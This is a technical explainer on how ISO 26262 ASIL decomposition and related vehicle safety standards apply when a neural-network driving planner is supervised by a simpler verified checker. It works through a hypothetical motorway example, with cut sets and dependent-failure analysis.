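# ASIL decomposition and safety-standard arguments for a learned driving function supervised by a verified checker

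## The learned driver, the checker and the standards that apply

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle in place of a human driver. In many designs, a neural network takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) and outputs a trajectory, which is the path and speed the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers train the network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can tell from its code how it will behave in a new situation. Some developers therefore place a second, much simpler component between the network and the vehicle's controls. It tests each trajectory against safety rules and blocks those that fail. The idea is that engineers who can show this component works have much less to show about the network. How far vehicle safety standards permit this reasoning depends on what they demand and of which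 component.

### Doer, checker and fallback

The machine-learned component that proposes the motion is the learned driver. The component that tests each proposal is the checker, and the fallback is whatever brings the vehicle to a safe condition after a rejection. Engineers know the arrangement as doer/checker, monitor/actuator or commander/monitor. ("Actuator" is an unlucky word here, since the same engineers use it for the motors that move the brakes and the steering. In monitor/actuator it means the software that issues the commands.)

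Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe the sequence in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The commander merges its processed sensor data into a picture of the surrounding objects, works out the free space in which the vehicle can move, and plans a trajectory through it. Meanwhile, the monitor computes its own free space, using software that the designers expect to be less complex and safer than the commander's. A final block checks whether the whole trajectory lies inside the monitor's free space. If it does, the block forwards the trajectory to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, it forwards nothing and a backup system takes over.

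The checking rule can be very simple. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a learned planner and a rule-based planner that share a single verifier. The verifier projects every other road user forward at its present velocity and discards a command if this forecast leads to a collision within two seconds for which the automated vehicle would be at fault. The system then tries the next best proposal rather than going straight to its fallback.

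*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the checker as a binary classifier because it either allows a proposal or intervenes. It can err by stopping a harmless trajectory or by letting a dangerous one through. Mehmed and colleagues give a machine-checked proof about their design, but the proof concerns only the harmless trajectories that a monitor wrongly stops. For the dangerous ones it wrongly passes, they rely on design diversity, ASIL decomposition and certification, and they assume that the commander and the two parts of the monitor fail independently and never together. Calling a checker "verified" therefore means that somebody has proved a particular property of it under stated assumptions, so the reader always needs to know which property.

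The idea of supervising a complex controller with a verified one is older than neural networks in cars. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened. The design is attractive because the whole vehicle's safety rests on what Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, call a "small trusted base": the monitor, the sensor hardware and the low-level controls. Components outside that base can be as large and opaque as their developers want.

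Industry has taken up the pattern. A working group of The Autonomous, a network of companies and researchers that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, compared architectures from the literature and commercial publications. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the designs the group judged most suitable for highly automated driving all combine doer, checker and fallback, partly because this makes it easier to divide safety requirements between components. The summary also names sufficient independence between the subsystems as a key difficulty. The group's criteria were qualitative. Mehmed also works for TTTech Auto, so the two publications are not entirely separate endorsements.

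### From a hazard to an ASIL

The principal safety standard for vehicle electronics is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest), to express how much rigour a safety requirement demands. A hazard analysis early in development, covered in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), determines the level.

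Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains the procedure as it stood in the first edition of 2011; the second edition, of 2018, uses the same three factors. Analysts list the ways in which the system could malfunction, place each malfunction in a driving situation, and grade the hazardous event that results. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, the frequency of the driving situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and the yardstick is an average driver with normal training and in a fit state to drive. If none of the three grades is zero, the analysts can simply add the numbers:

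- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D
- S + E + C = 9 gives ASIL C
- S + E + C = 8 gives ASIL B
- S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A

An event is classed as QM ("quality management") if the sum is 6 or less or any term in it is zero. Such an event needs ordinary good engineering but no special safety measures.

Analysts derive a safety goal from each hazardous event, usually to prevent the malfunction behind it. They break the goal down into requirements on particular components, and each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. For hardware, the ASIL sets a target failure rate, which Schildbach gives as 10 random failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Software errors come from mistakes in specification or coding rather than wear, and testing cannot find them all, so the standard relies on a disciplined development process instead. Neural networks fit this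 approach badly. Schildbach observes that it is difficult to enforce or verify predefined safety goals for algorithms built on machine learning. A learned driver that inherits ASIL D will therefore have difficulty meeting its requirements. The natural solution is ASIL decomposition, which replaces one requirement with redundant requirements on independent components, some of which may then carry a lower level.

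The ASIL is so often D because of controllability. The industry grades automation on a scale defined by SAE International, an engineering society. Up to Level 2, a human driver watches the road all the time. At Level 3, the system drives and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody needs to be ready to take over. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. It uses a lane-keeping assistant to show how an attentive driver lowers the required ASIL. No driver can control a violent jerk of the steering, so the protection against it must meet ASIL D. But that protection can be a simple limit on steering force, which needs no view of the road. A gentle drift out of the lane stays within the limit, but the driver corrects it, so the hazard is usually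 rated QM.

The steering limiter is in effect the easiest kind of checker, and its success at Level 2 is little reassurance for Level 3. At Level 3 no attentive driver is there to correct a gentle drift, so some component must perceive the lane to detect it. Werling and colleagues conclude that the division of labour then no longer works, and that every component involved in detecting a dangerous situation and reacting to it must meet high safety requirements. Schildbach likewise rates controllability as C3 in general from Level 3 upwards.

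ISO 26262 defines controllability through the timely reactions of the driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition cannot apply directly where there is no driver. It proposes rating how reliably the vehicle can hand control to its own fallback in time, using four classes parallel to C0 to C3. The paper offers these classes as a supplement for standards bodies to consider, and they are not part of the standard. A developer using them would need to avoid counting a good fallback twice, first to lower a hazard's rating and then to meet the lowered requirement.

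### A motorway example

A hypothetical Level 3 function drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h. (BMW's system is limited to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.) A neural planner proposes the trajectory, a checker with its own sensing tests it, and a fallback can stop the car. One of the safety goals is that the car must not drive into an obstacle ahead.

At motorway speed a collision with a stationary lorry can kill, which gives S3. Drivers meet slower or standing traffic every day, which gives E4. The person behind the wheel is reading and has no chance of reacting, which gives C3. The sum is 10, so the safety goal receives ASIL D. If the same person had been watching the road, the analysts might have defended C1. With S3 and E4 unchanged, the sum would then have been 8, which gives ASIL B.

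At 130 km/h a car covers about 72 metres in two seconds. The two planners in *Mosaic* each came with an emergency brake of 4.05 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car needs about 161 metres to stop. A checker that checked only two seconds ahead would reject the fatal trajectory in the example when the crash was already unavoidable. In the original planners the two-second check worked only below 5 metres per second, where stopping takes about three metres. The motorway checker's rule must therefore cover a much longer stretch of road, and the checker must be able to sense that far ahead.

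### Five documents

If the car hits the lorry, a faulty memory chip may have corrupted a distance value, or every part may have worked as its designers intended and the perception software mistook the pale side of the trailer for open sky. The two crashes look alike from outside, but they fall under different standards.

The memory fault falls under ISO 26262:2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* gives the scope as hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and explicitly excludes the systems' nominal performance. Werling and colleagues explain that the standard therefore assumes the specification is safe and covers only departures from it. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, driving fast into one is not a malfunction.

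The pale trailer case falls under ISO 21448, also an International Standard, first published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It provides an argument framework and guidance for hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are inadequate specifications or performance limits that exist even when nothing is broken. It applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. In principle, the two standards therefore neither overlap nor leave a gap. Werling and colleagues found the boundary harder to work with in practice, because some effort was duplicated and there was a risk that nobody would take responsibility for other issues.

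ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components, and it concentrates on machine learning. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than an International Standard needs. Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. They find that existing standards do not say how to do this for Level 3 systems.

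ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole automated driving system. It gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety at Levels 3 and 4, from design through testing to the period after release. It is a Technical Specification, which ranks below an International Standard, and it replaced a 2020 technical report.

The American body UL Standards & Engagement publishes UL 4600, a standard whose third and current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It prescribes no particular design and centres on the safety case, which *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. ISO 26262 also involves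 a safety case. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report a reading on which ISO 26262 lets developers assemble the argument just before release, whereas under UL 4600 they build the product around it. They add that ISO 26262 in principle allows developers to revisit earlier work.

None of the five is a law. Schildbach describes the legal weight of ISO 26262 as indirect. In Germany, for instance, a manufacturer may escape liability for a defect that the state of technology made impossible to detect, and the standard counts as a more or less complete record of that state. Loba and colleagues note that international rules do require a safety argument before an automated vehicle can receive type approval. Following the standards may not be enough to produce that argument. Werling and colleagues, whose framework supported a regulatory approval,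 hold that existing standards alone do not provide the means to validate a system at Level 3 or above, and they added statistical methods of their own.

All four ISO documents are under revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a planned ISO 8800 series, this time as projects for full International Standards. They are ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. The second edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), reached the working-draft study stage in July, and ISO also lists a revision of ISO/TS 5083. The revision of ISO 26262 is furthest along. On 14 October 2026, a twelve-week ballot opened on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on supporting processes, along with ballots on *Part 5* (2026), on hardware, and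 *Part 10* (2026), the guidelines. The rules for ASIL decomposition are in Part 9. Comments on its second working draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), closed in March, but the 2018 edition is still the published text, so a developer who wants to shift the safety burden from the learned driver to the checker has to argue from that edition.

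## How ASIL decomposition works and the argument built on it

Clause 5 of Part 9 gives the rules on decomposition, clause 6 covers the coexistence of elements, and clause 7 covers dependent failures. Under clause 5, engineers allocate the redundant requirements to two independent elements, which can be anything from a whole subsystem to a single unit of software. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) notes that engineers can decompose requirements at any level of the design, and recommends doing it as early as possible.

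### The permitted splits

The standard fixes which lower levels may go together. No Magic, which makes modelling software for engineers, reproduces the valid combinations in its documentation:

| Original ASIL | One element carries the whole ASIL | Both elements carry an ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| D | D(D) + QM(D) | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| C | C(C) + QM(C) | B(C) + A(C) |
| B | B(B) + QM(B) | A(B) + A(B) |
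| A | A(A) + QM(A) | none |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original requirement, before any decomposition. Engineers develop a B(D) requirement to ASIL B, and if they decompose it again, the resulting requirements keep the D. For example, B(D) can become A(D) + A(D), so two rounds can turn one ASIL D requirement into four A(D) requirements.

In *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues express the table as a sum. They set QM to 0, A to 1, B to 2, C to 3 and D to 4, and the levels of the redundant elements must add up to at least the original level. (This sum is unrelated to the sum of severity, exposure and controllability that produced the original ASIL.) They point out that the industry works with levels of stringency because techniques for estimating the probability of software failure are immature. The numbers are a convention,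 so 2 + 2 = 4 does not imply that two ASIL B components fail together as rarely as one ASIL D component fails alone.

### What each element must achieve, and what stays at ASIL D

According to Schildbach, the two elements must be redundant towards the parent requirement, meaning that each must be able to satisfy it alone. If a camera system detected only cars and a radar system only lorries, neither could prevent every collision alone, and both would keep the original ASIL. The elements must also be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL.

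A worked example in *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, by the Japanese blogger sakurai (2018), shows how literally engineers can take the condition. A control unit has an ASIL D requirement not to send a certain "on" signal while the car is moving. In the example, sakurai writes this requirement twice, once for the microcontroller and once for a plain circuit that cuts the signal whenever the car moves. Under clause 5.4.7, the circuit can take D(D) because it is the safety mechanism, which leaves QM(D) for the microcontroller. The company can keep using its existing microcontroller software.

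Decomposition relaxes fewer requirements than the label QM(D) suggests. It lowers the requirements for systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design and code, but leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged. When a reader called Wyatt asked what remained for the QM(D) microcontroller, sakurai cited clause 5.4.5 and answered that it had no safety requirements for systematic failures but still had ASIL D targets for random ones. Wyatt pointed to clause 5.4.12, which requires engineers to integrate the decomposed elements to the original ASIL. Confirmation measures (independent reviews, audits and assessments) also follow the original ASIL. A company that gives its learned driver QM(D) must therefore still integrate it with the checker to ASIL D and include the network's computer in the ASIL D hardware calculation.

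Wyatt also questioned whether the lopsided split is acceptable, because in QM(B) + B(B) only the monitor can detect its own faults and switch to a safe state, while in A(B) + A(B) each element can. The reply was that ISO 26262 never mandates a redundant architecture, and that a safety mechanism can be either a second full function or a monitor. This is one engineer's reading, but it fits the table, which permits the lopsided split at every level.

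### Safety mechanisms and elements that merely coexist

Adding a monitor does not by itself lower any ASIL. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) demonstrates this with a controller that starts an electric motor when several sensors give the right combination of readings. Starting the motor at the wrong moment is an ASIL D hazard, but only above a certain vehicle speed. The engineers add a speed sensor and software that blocks the motor above that speed. This makes an unwanted start less likely but does not change any of the ASILs.

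Decomposition also requires independence, but the old and new software still share a processor, its memory and an operating system. Favaro and Piovesan judge that separating them in software raises too many issues, so they move the speed check to a small programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, at about a tenth of the cost of a full microprocessor. They assign D(D) to the chip and lower the processor's application software to QM. The talk predates the first edition of the standard by some months, but its rule that decomposition does not lower hardware targets matches the one Sakurai reports from the 2018 text.

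Clause 6 instead covers elements with different ASILs that share a control unit but do different jobs. For example, braking software at ASIL D might run beside a QM program that displays the remaining range. By default, the display program would also have to be developed to ASIL D. Its developers can keep it at QM by showing freedom from interference, meaning that its faults cannot cascade into the braking software. They don't have to rule out a common cause that stops both programs, because the display plays no part in braking.

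Unlike the display program, a learned driver commands the motion and can violate the safety goal directly, so freedom from interference is not enough to justify QM. Favaro and Piovesan describe another shortcut, which is to show that an element cannot violate the goal. They show this for the motor's power electronics, because the motor turns only on precisely timed signals that a defective circuit could not produce. This does not work for a learned driver, because a defective planner can easily produce a trajectory that leads into a lorry. The only remaining route to QM is decomposition, which requires independence, a stricter condition than freedom from interference.

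### The precedent in engine control

The D(D) + QM(D) pattern has a well-known precedent in E-Gas, a standard monitoring concept for engine control that predates ISO 26262. Once electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine, a software error could make a car accelerate on its own. The E-Gas-Arbeitskreis, a working group of the German automotive association VDA, produced the concept to address this risk.

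The concept has three levels. Level 1 is the engine control software, which reads the pedal and controls air, fuel and ignition. Level 2 uses a simpler calculation to find the highest torque that the pedal position can justify, and cuts the power if the engine's estimated torque exceeds that limit. Level 3 checks the processor with the help of a separate monitoring chip, which sends the processor test questions and disables the engine's output stages if the answers are wrong or late. In ISO 26262 notation, the large and frequently changed level 1 software can then be QM(X), while the monitoring has the full ASIL X.

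In a safety document for its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2022) describes E-Gas as a well-trusted architecture that engineers may use for other applications, provided the concept suits the new application in terms of diagnosis feasibility, time constraints, environment and robustness.

That proviso is harder to meet in automated driving for two reasons. First, E-Gas Level 2 can compare torque with the pedal position, which shows how much acceleration the driver wants, and a torque above that is wrong whatever the traffic is doing. A checker supervising a learned driving function has no pedal input and must work out from the road what motion is acceptable. Second, cutting the power is a good response when a human driver can steer the car to the side. Schildbach observes that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes functions of this kind, where switching off after a fault leads to a safe state, whereas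 automated vehicles have to keep operating. So although the success of E-Gas is good evidence for the pattern, it is rather weak support for using it over a neural planner.

### Why a neural network is hard to develop to ASIL D

Developers need the pattern because they cannot build the network to ASIL D. Part 6 of the standard covers software, and how strongly it recommends each method depends on the ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition listed for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a machine-learned component at all. For example, a trained model has no equivalent of the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) also lists code inspection and structural coverage as methods that do not work for networks. Structural coverage measures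 how much of the code the tests have exercised. A network runs through nearly the same code for every image, so tests on a few images can reach full coverage while revealing almost nothing.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace the difficulty to the lack of a specification and the network's opacity. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state completely what a component must do and then verify each design step against that statement. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, and a training set is no substitute because it covers only the cases it contains. Because the network is opaque, people also cannot review it as they would review a program.

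They measured the damage with a score for each ASIL *a*:

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

The sums run over all verification methods, or all testing methods. R(m,a) is 1 if the standard recommends method *m* at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. A score of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores were:

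| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural planner typically presents both obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that combination, but a method that works despite both obstacles must also work despite each one alone. The combined scores can therefore be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

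These figures measure how well the standard's methods fit, not how well networks drive. Salay and Czarnecki also propose new requirements suited to machine learning. In the earlier analysis, Salay and colleagues are more pessimistic about high ASILs. They think better training data alone is unlikely ever to bring the error rate low enough, and they call for fault tolerance. For example, they suggest making the learned component choose from a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours. They also advise against encouraging end-to-end networks in the standard. These networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands and have no stable internal components to assess. A checker appeals to developers partly because it seems to make that advice unnecessary.

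### The proposal to move the burden

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner combined ASIL decomposition with a monitor/actuator pair. The complex autonomy software can have a low ASIL if the monitor has a sufficiently high one and detects every possible fault in that software. This helps most when the monitor is much simpler than the software. They added that something must also detect latent faults in the monitor, because a monitor that has failed silently leaves the software unsupervised. They also noted that the pair shuts down when it finds a fault, so a vehicle that must keep driving needs something more.

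Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, tie the idea more closely to the text of the standards. A monitoring mechanism is one of five concepts they compare. Developers must analyse common-cause and cascading failures between the network and the monitor and remove their causes. They can then treat the network as "non-safety related", and they develop the monitor to the ASIL originally assigned to the network. According to the paper's comparison table, monitoring gives assurance for the system as a whole but none for the network's development process or its output.

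Clause 5 does not go as far as calling a QM(D) element "non-safety related". The element still has a safety requirement, which its makers may fulfil with ordinary quality management, and it remains subject to the ASIL D rules on hardware and integration. The learned driver is one of two elements that are each supposed to achieve the safety goal of not hitting a lorry, whereas a range display is unrelated to that goal.

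The idea has kept its appeal as the networks have changed. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) calls decomposition a critical concept in ISO 26262 and describes it as reducing "overall system safety requirements" through redundancy and diversification. That wording slightly overstates the effect, because decomposition lowers the rigour required of individual elements but leaves the ASIL of the vehicle's safety goal unchanged.

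### The argument in five premises

Proponents rarely write the argument out in full. For a given safety goal, it needs the following premises:

1. The checker alone can satisfy the safety goal, whatever the learned driver proposes.
2. The checker and the inputs on which it relies merit the full ASIL of that goal.
3. The learned driver and the checker are sufficiently independent.
4. A safe response follows every rejection.
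5. The risk that remains, including the risk from components that are not broken, is acceptable.

*Conclusion:* the developer may rest most of the safety burden on the checker and develop the learned driver as QM.

Premises 1 and 3 apply the conditions of clause 5 to this design. Premise 2 combines the D(D) half of the split with the ordinary rule of inheritance, because a checker developed to ASIL D achieves little if the obstacle list it uses was not developed to that level. Premise 4 states explicitly what could be assumed for the engine monitor. Favaro and Piovesan likewise require both elements of a decomposition to adopt the same safe state.

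Premise 5, unlike the others, is needed because ISO excludes nominal performance from the scope of Part 9. A developer could therefore satisfy every rule on decomposition and still have a car that crashes even when all its parts are working. Premises 1 to 4 can at best justify the label QM(D) for one safety goal. To conclude that the car is safe enough, the developer also needs premise 5 and must repeat the argument for every safety goal that the learned driver could violate.

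### The motorway car, and why B(D) + B(D) is harder

The hypothetical motorway car must not drive into an obstacle ahead, and this goal has ASIL D. Under the argument, its neural planner takes QM(D) and its checker takes D(D). Azevedo and colleagues offer a way to test such an allocation. Their tool searches a model of the system for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause a hazard. A failure that causes the hazard alone inherits the full ASIL. Failures that cause it only in combination can share the ASIL, as long as their levels add up. For the motorway car, the cut sets would include these:

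- The planner proposes a fatal trajectory, and the checker passes it.
- The planner proposes a fatal trajectory, and the fallback fails to stop the car.
- A sensor on which the planner and the checker both depend misses the lorry.
- The brakes fail.

If the planner has level 0, the checker and the fallback must each have level 4 to make up the sum. A failure of either the shared sensor or the brakes can cause the collision by itself, so both need ASIL D whatever level the planner has. The learned driver is easy to certify because nearly everything around it has to meet the highest level.

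Under the permitted alternative, B(D) + B(D), the planner, the checker and the fallback could all be at level 2. Azevedo and colleagues use a rough cost scale on which QM costs 0, ASIL B 20 and ASIL D 50. On that scale, the three components cost 60 in this balanced design and 100 in the lopsided one. They warn that two components with the same ASIL will probably differ in cost, and a neural network is an extreme case.

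For the balanced design, the developer has to show that the network itself meets ASIL B, and the obstacles are the same as at ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki's scores hardly vary between levels (the standard deviation across the four ASILs is at most 0.03), so the standard's verification methods fit a network about as badly at ASIL B as at ASIL D. The lower levels are somewhat easier because the standard strongly recommends fewer methods there, and Salay and colleagues found that most of the highly recommended techniques that suit machine learning are at those levels. But only QM removes the software requirements of Part 6 altogether. The same objection applies to C(D) + A(D), because the network must still meet ASIL A even with the checker at ASIL C.

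The two designs also rely on different evidence. A reader can accept the D(D) + QM(D) argument without trusting any of the developer's claims about the network's training. The B(D) + B(D) argument relies on the network's development for half the required rigour. If that half fails, only a checker built to ASIL B protects a safety goal rated ASIL D.

Adding a second network does not solve the problem either. Morikawa and Matsubara consider using three or more networks with different designs, inputs or training data, and hope to treat a simultaneous error in all of them as negligible. They concede that they know of no concept other than ASIL decomposition for reducing the assigned level, so each network may still need measures against systematic failures at the original ASIL. For conventional processors, Favaro and Piovesan had already dismissed B(D) + B(D) as too expensive because it requires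 two roughly equivalent processors and two deliberately different sets of software. Developers who want to keep the network out of the argument are therefore left with D(D) + QM(D), where the checker must be sufficient on its own.

### Which safety goals a checker can enforce alone

Favaro and Piovesan's speed check works because its rule is stricter than the goal requires. The chip cannot determine whether a command to start the motor is correct, so above the threshold speed it blocks every such command. This is acceptable because the motor isn't needed at that speed. A checker for driving could also guarantee that the car never hits anything by rejecting every trajectory that moves it, but then the car could not drive. The difficulty with premise 1 is finding a rule strict enough to guarantee the goal and loose enough to let the car drive.

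For some goals, the checker can easily recognise a violation from the command and the state of the car, without a view of the road. The steering limiter works this way, and so does a comparison of two numbers that keeps the planned speed below 130 km/h.

A stationary obstacle is harder, but premise 1 can still hold. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* the deceleration its fallback can achieve, and τ the longest delay between a check and the start of braking. The car has room to stop if the free distance ahead is at least

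vτ + v²/(2a).

Suppose that the car has this room now, and that the checker approves a proposal only if the car will still have it at the next check. If the checker rejects a proposal, the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. If it approves one, the car still has enough room at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. The car therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the planner proposes. At 130 km/h, with a deceleration of 4.05 metres per second squared and an assumed delay of half a second, the required distance is about 179 metres. The argument assumes nothing about the network, but it does assume that the checker detects the obstacle and that the brakes deliver the deceleration, which premises 2 and 4 cover.

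The proof fails when the obstacle can move into the car's path. Suppose a lorry on a slip road is travelling parallel to the car and is about to run out of lane. A good driver expects it to pull across and slows down early. A checker that projects every vehicle forward at its present velocity, as the verifier in *Mosaic* does, predicts no collision and approves full speed. When the lorry pulls out 60 metres ahead, the checker rejects the next proposal, but the car no longer has room to stop. The developer could require enough space for any vehicle to cut in at any moment, but then the car could hardly use a busy motorway.

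The other option is to weaken the goal, as *Mosaic* does by counting only collisions for which the automated vehicle is at fault. A checker may well be able to enforce this weaker goal by itself. But the hazard analysis assigned ASIL D to a goal that makes no exception for other people's mistakes, so a developer who narrows the goal to suit the checker has to account for the collisions it no longer covers. In the slip-road case, the car relies on the planner's anticipation to avoid those collisions.

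Driving can be dangerous even when the car is not on course to hit anything. Suppose the planner stops the car in the middle lane of a clear motorway. A checker that looks only for collisions ahead would allow this, even though it endangers the traffic behind. The developer could add a rule that permits hard braking only when the checker detects an obstacle, but this rule would block necessary braking when the planner responds to a real obstacle that the checker has missed. To prevent needless braking safely, the checker would have to establish that the road is clear, which is a much stronger claim than that it has found a reason to stop.

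Duties raise a similar problem. The motorway car must ask the person to take over before the motorway ends, move out of a lane that is closing, and make way for an ambulance. A checker can catch an omission only if it has its own way to detect that the duty has arisen, such as a map, a reading of temporary signs or a siren detector. Each addition makes the checker more like a second driver and takes away some of the simplicity that made it easier to verify than the network. Favaro and Piovesan faced a small version of this trade-off in their motor controller. In one variant they gave the higher ASIL to the main processor, partly because the low-cost safety element might be too simple for more complex safety functions.

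If premise 1 has a gap, the planner can violate a safety goal without breaking any rule that the checker applies. The planner's failure is then a cut set by itself, a single-point failure that causes the hazard alone. No second element shares the ASIL, so the network inherits the full level for that goal. A motorway car's planner can therefore be QM(D) for stationary lorries but ASIL D, or whatever the hazard analysis assigns, for needless stops in a live lane. An element takes the highest level among the goals it serves, so one such goal returns the whole network to the level that the checker was meant to let it avoid.

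## Independence between the learned driver and the checker

For some goals, such as stopping for a stationary lorry, the checker's rule can be strict enough, but it helps only if the checker is working correctly when the planner makes a mistake. Premise 3 therefore requires that no single cause can make both the planner and the checker fail. ISO 26262 calls this condition sufficient independence, and engineers demonstrate it with the dependent failure analysis in clause 7 of Part 9.

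### Cascading and common-cause failures

Failures of two elements are dependent if they occur together more often than chance alone would produce. Schmid (2021), in a thesis on automated vehicles that keep driving after a fault, gives the condition for elements A and B as

P(A and B fail) > P(A fails) × P(B fails).

ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event directly causes several elements to fail. Schmid reports that the 2011 edition was ambiguous about how to classify a fault that spread through several components before disabling more than one element. The 2018 edition resolved this by classifying parallel, direct failures as common-cause and sequential ones as cascading.

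Freedom from interference rules out only cascading failures. Independence also requires that no common cause violates a safety goal, as exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains. The distinction predates ISO 26262. *Independence and Non-interference* (2009) took it from EASIS, an earlier project on vehicle electronics, and found independence particularly necessary between a function and its own safety mechanism.

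Suppose the planner and the checker in the motorway car run on one computer. A bug makes the planner write past the end of its memory and fill the checker's obstacle list with zeros. The checker then detects no obstacles and approves a trajectory into the lorry. This is a cascading failure, so the two elements lack freedom from interference.

The engineers then protect the checker's memory, but both programs still take the time from one clock, and a hardware fault makes it run 10% fast. Each program calculates the closing speed by dividing the change in distance by the time elapsed, so when the true speed is 130 km/h, both get about 118 km/h. The checker uses this speed in the stopping formula and calculates that the car needs about 149 metres of free road, when it needs about 179. It therefore approves a trajectory that leaves the car roughly 30 metres short. The elements have freedom from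 interference, because neither program disturbed the other, but they are not independent, because the same clock fault made both wrong.

Clause 6 uses "interference" only for cascading failures that run from a lower ASIL to a higher one. As exida points out, two elements with the same ASIL cannot interfere in that sense, even though one may still cause the other to fail. A developer who chose the B(D) + B(D) split and looked only for clause 6 interference between the planner and the checker would have no reason to report the memory bug.

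### How much the lopsided split relies on independence

With D(D) + QM(D), common-cause failures may look harmless. The argument already allows the planner to propose anything, so an event that disables both elements does no more damage than one that disables the checker alone. Premise 2 already requires ASIL D for whatever the checker relies on, including its clock and power supply. On this view, the only dependence to worry about is a failure that cascades from the planner to the checker, because the checker would then be only as reliable as QM software.

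That is mostly right for hardware faults, but it fails for mistakes that ASIL D development does not catch. A team can correctly implement a wrong requirement, which leaves a gap in the checker. The gap may never cause a crash if the planner handles those situations well, but if the planner tends to fail in the same situations, nothing protects the car. Independence would be unnecessary only if the checker were perfect, which is unlikely for a checker that has to interpret a road. The B(D) + B(D) split relies on independence even more, since neither element alone has the rigour that the safety goal demands.

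### A dependent failure analysis of the motorway car

The engineers start by listing initiators, which are the events that could set off a dependent failure. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for vehicles, publishes a checklist of these called *DFA failure initiators*. It covers shared resources such as libraries and the operating system, communication between the elements, information that both receive, and unintended effects such as one program using up the processor's time. It also covers development factors, such as the same personnel and the same programming language. The checklist rates every entry as medium importance, so the ratings don't help engineers decide where to begin. Because it is a software checklist, the engineers must add power supplies and clocks themselves. It also has no entry for training data.

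For components carried over from earlier vehicles, *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* recommends using their diagnostic specifications instead. These record the failures that each subsystem can detect and how it reacts. Experts on the subsystem review the specification as if there were no human driver. The paper applies this method to the service brakes of the lorry maker Scania. In the motorway car, the review could reveal a brake unit that responds to a fault by lighting a warning lamp, which the person in the driver's seat may not see because they are reading.

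Next, the engineers trace the coupling path, the route by which an initiator reaches both elements. This step rules out some candidate initiators. In the Eclipse S-CORE checklist, for example, a library counts as shared only if both the function and its safety mechanisms use it.

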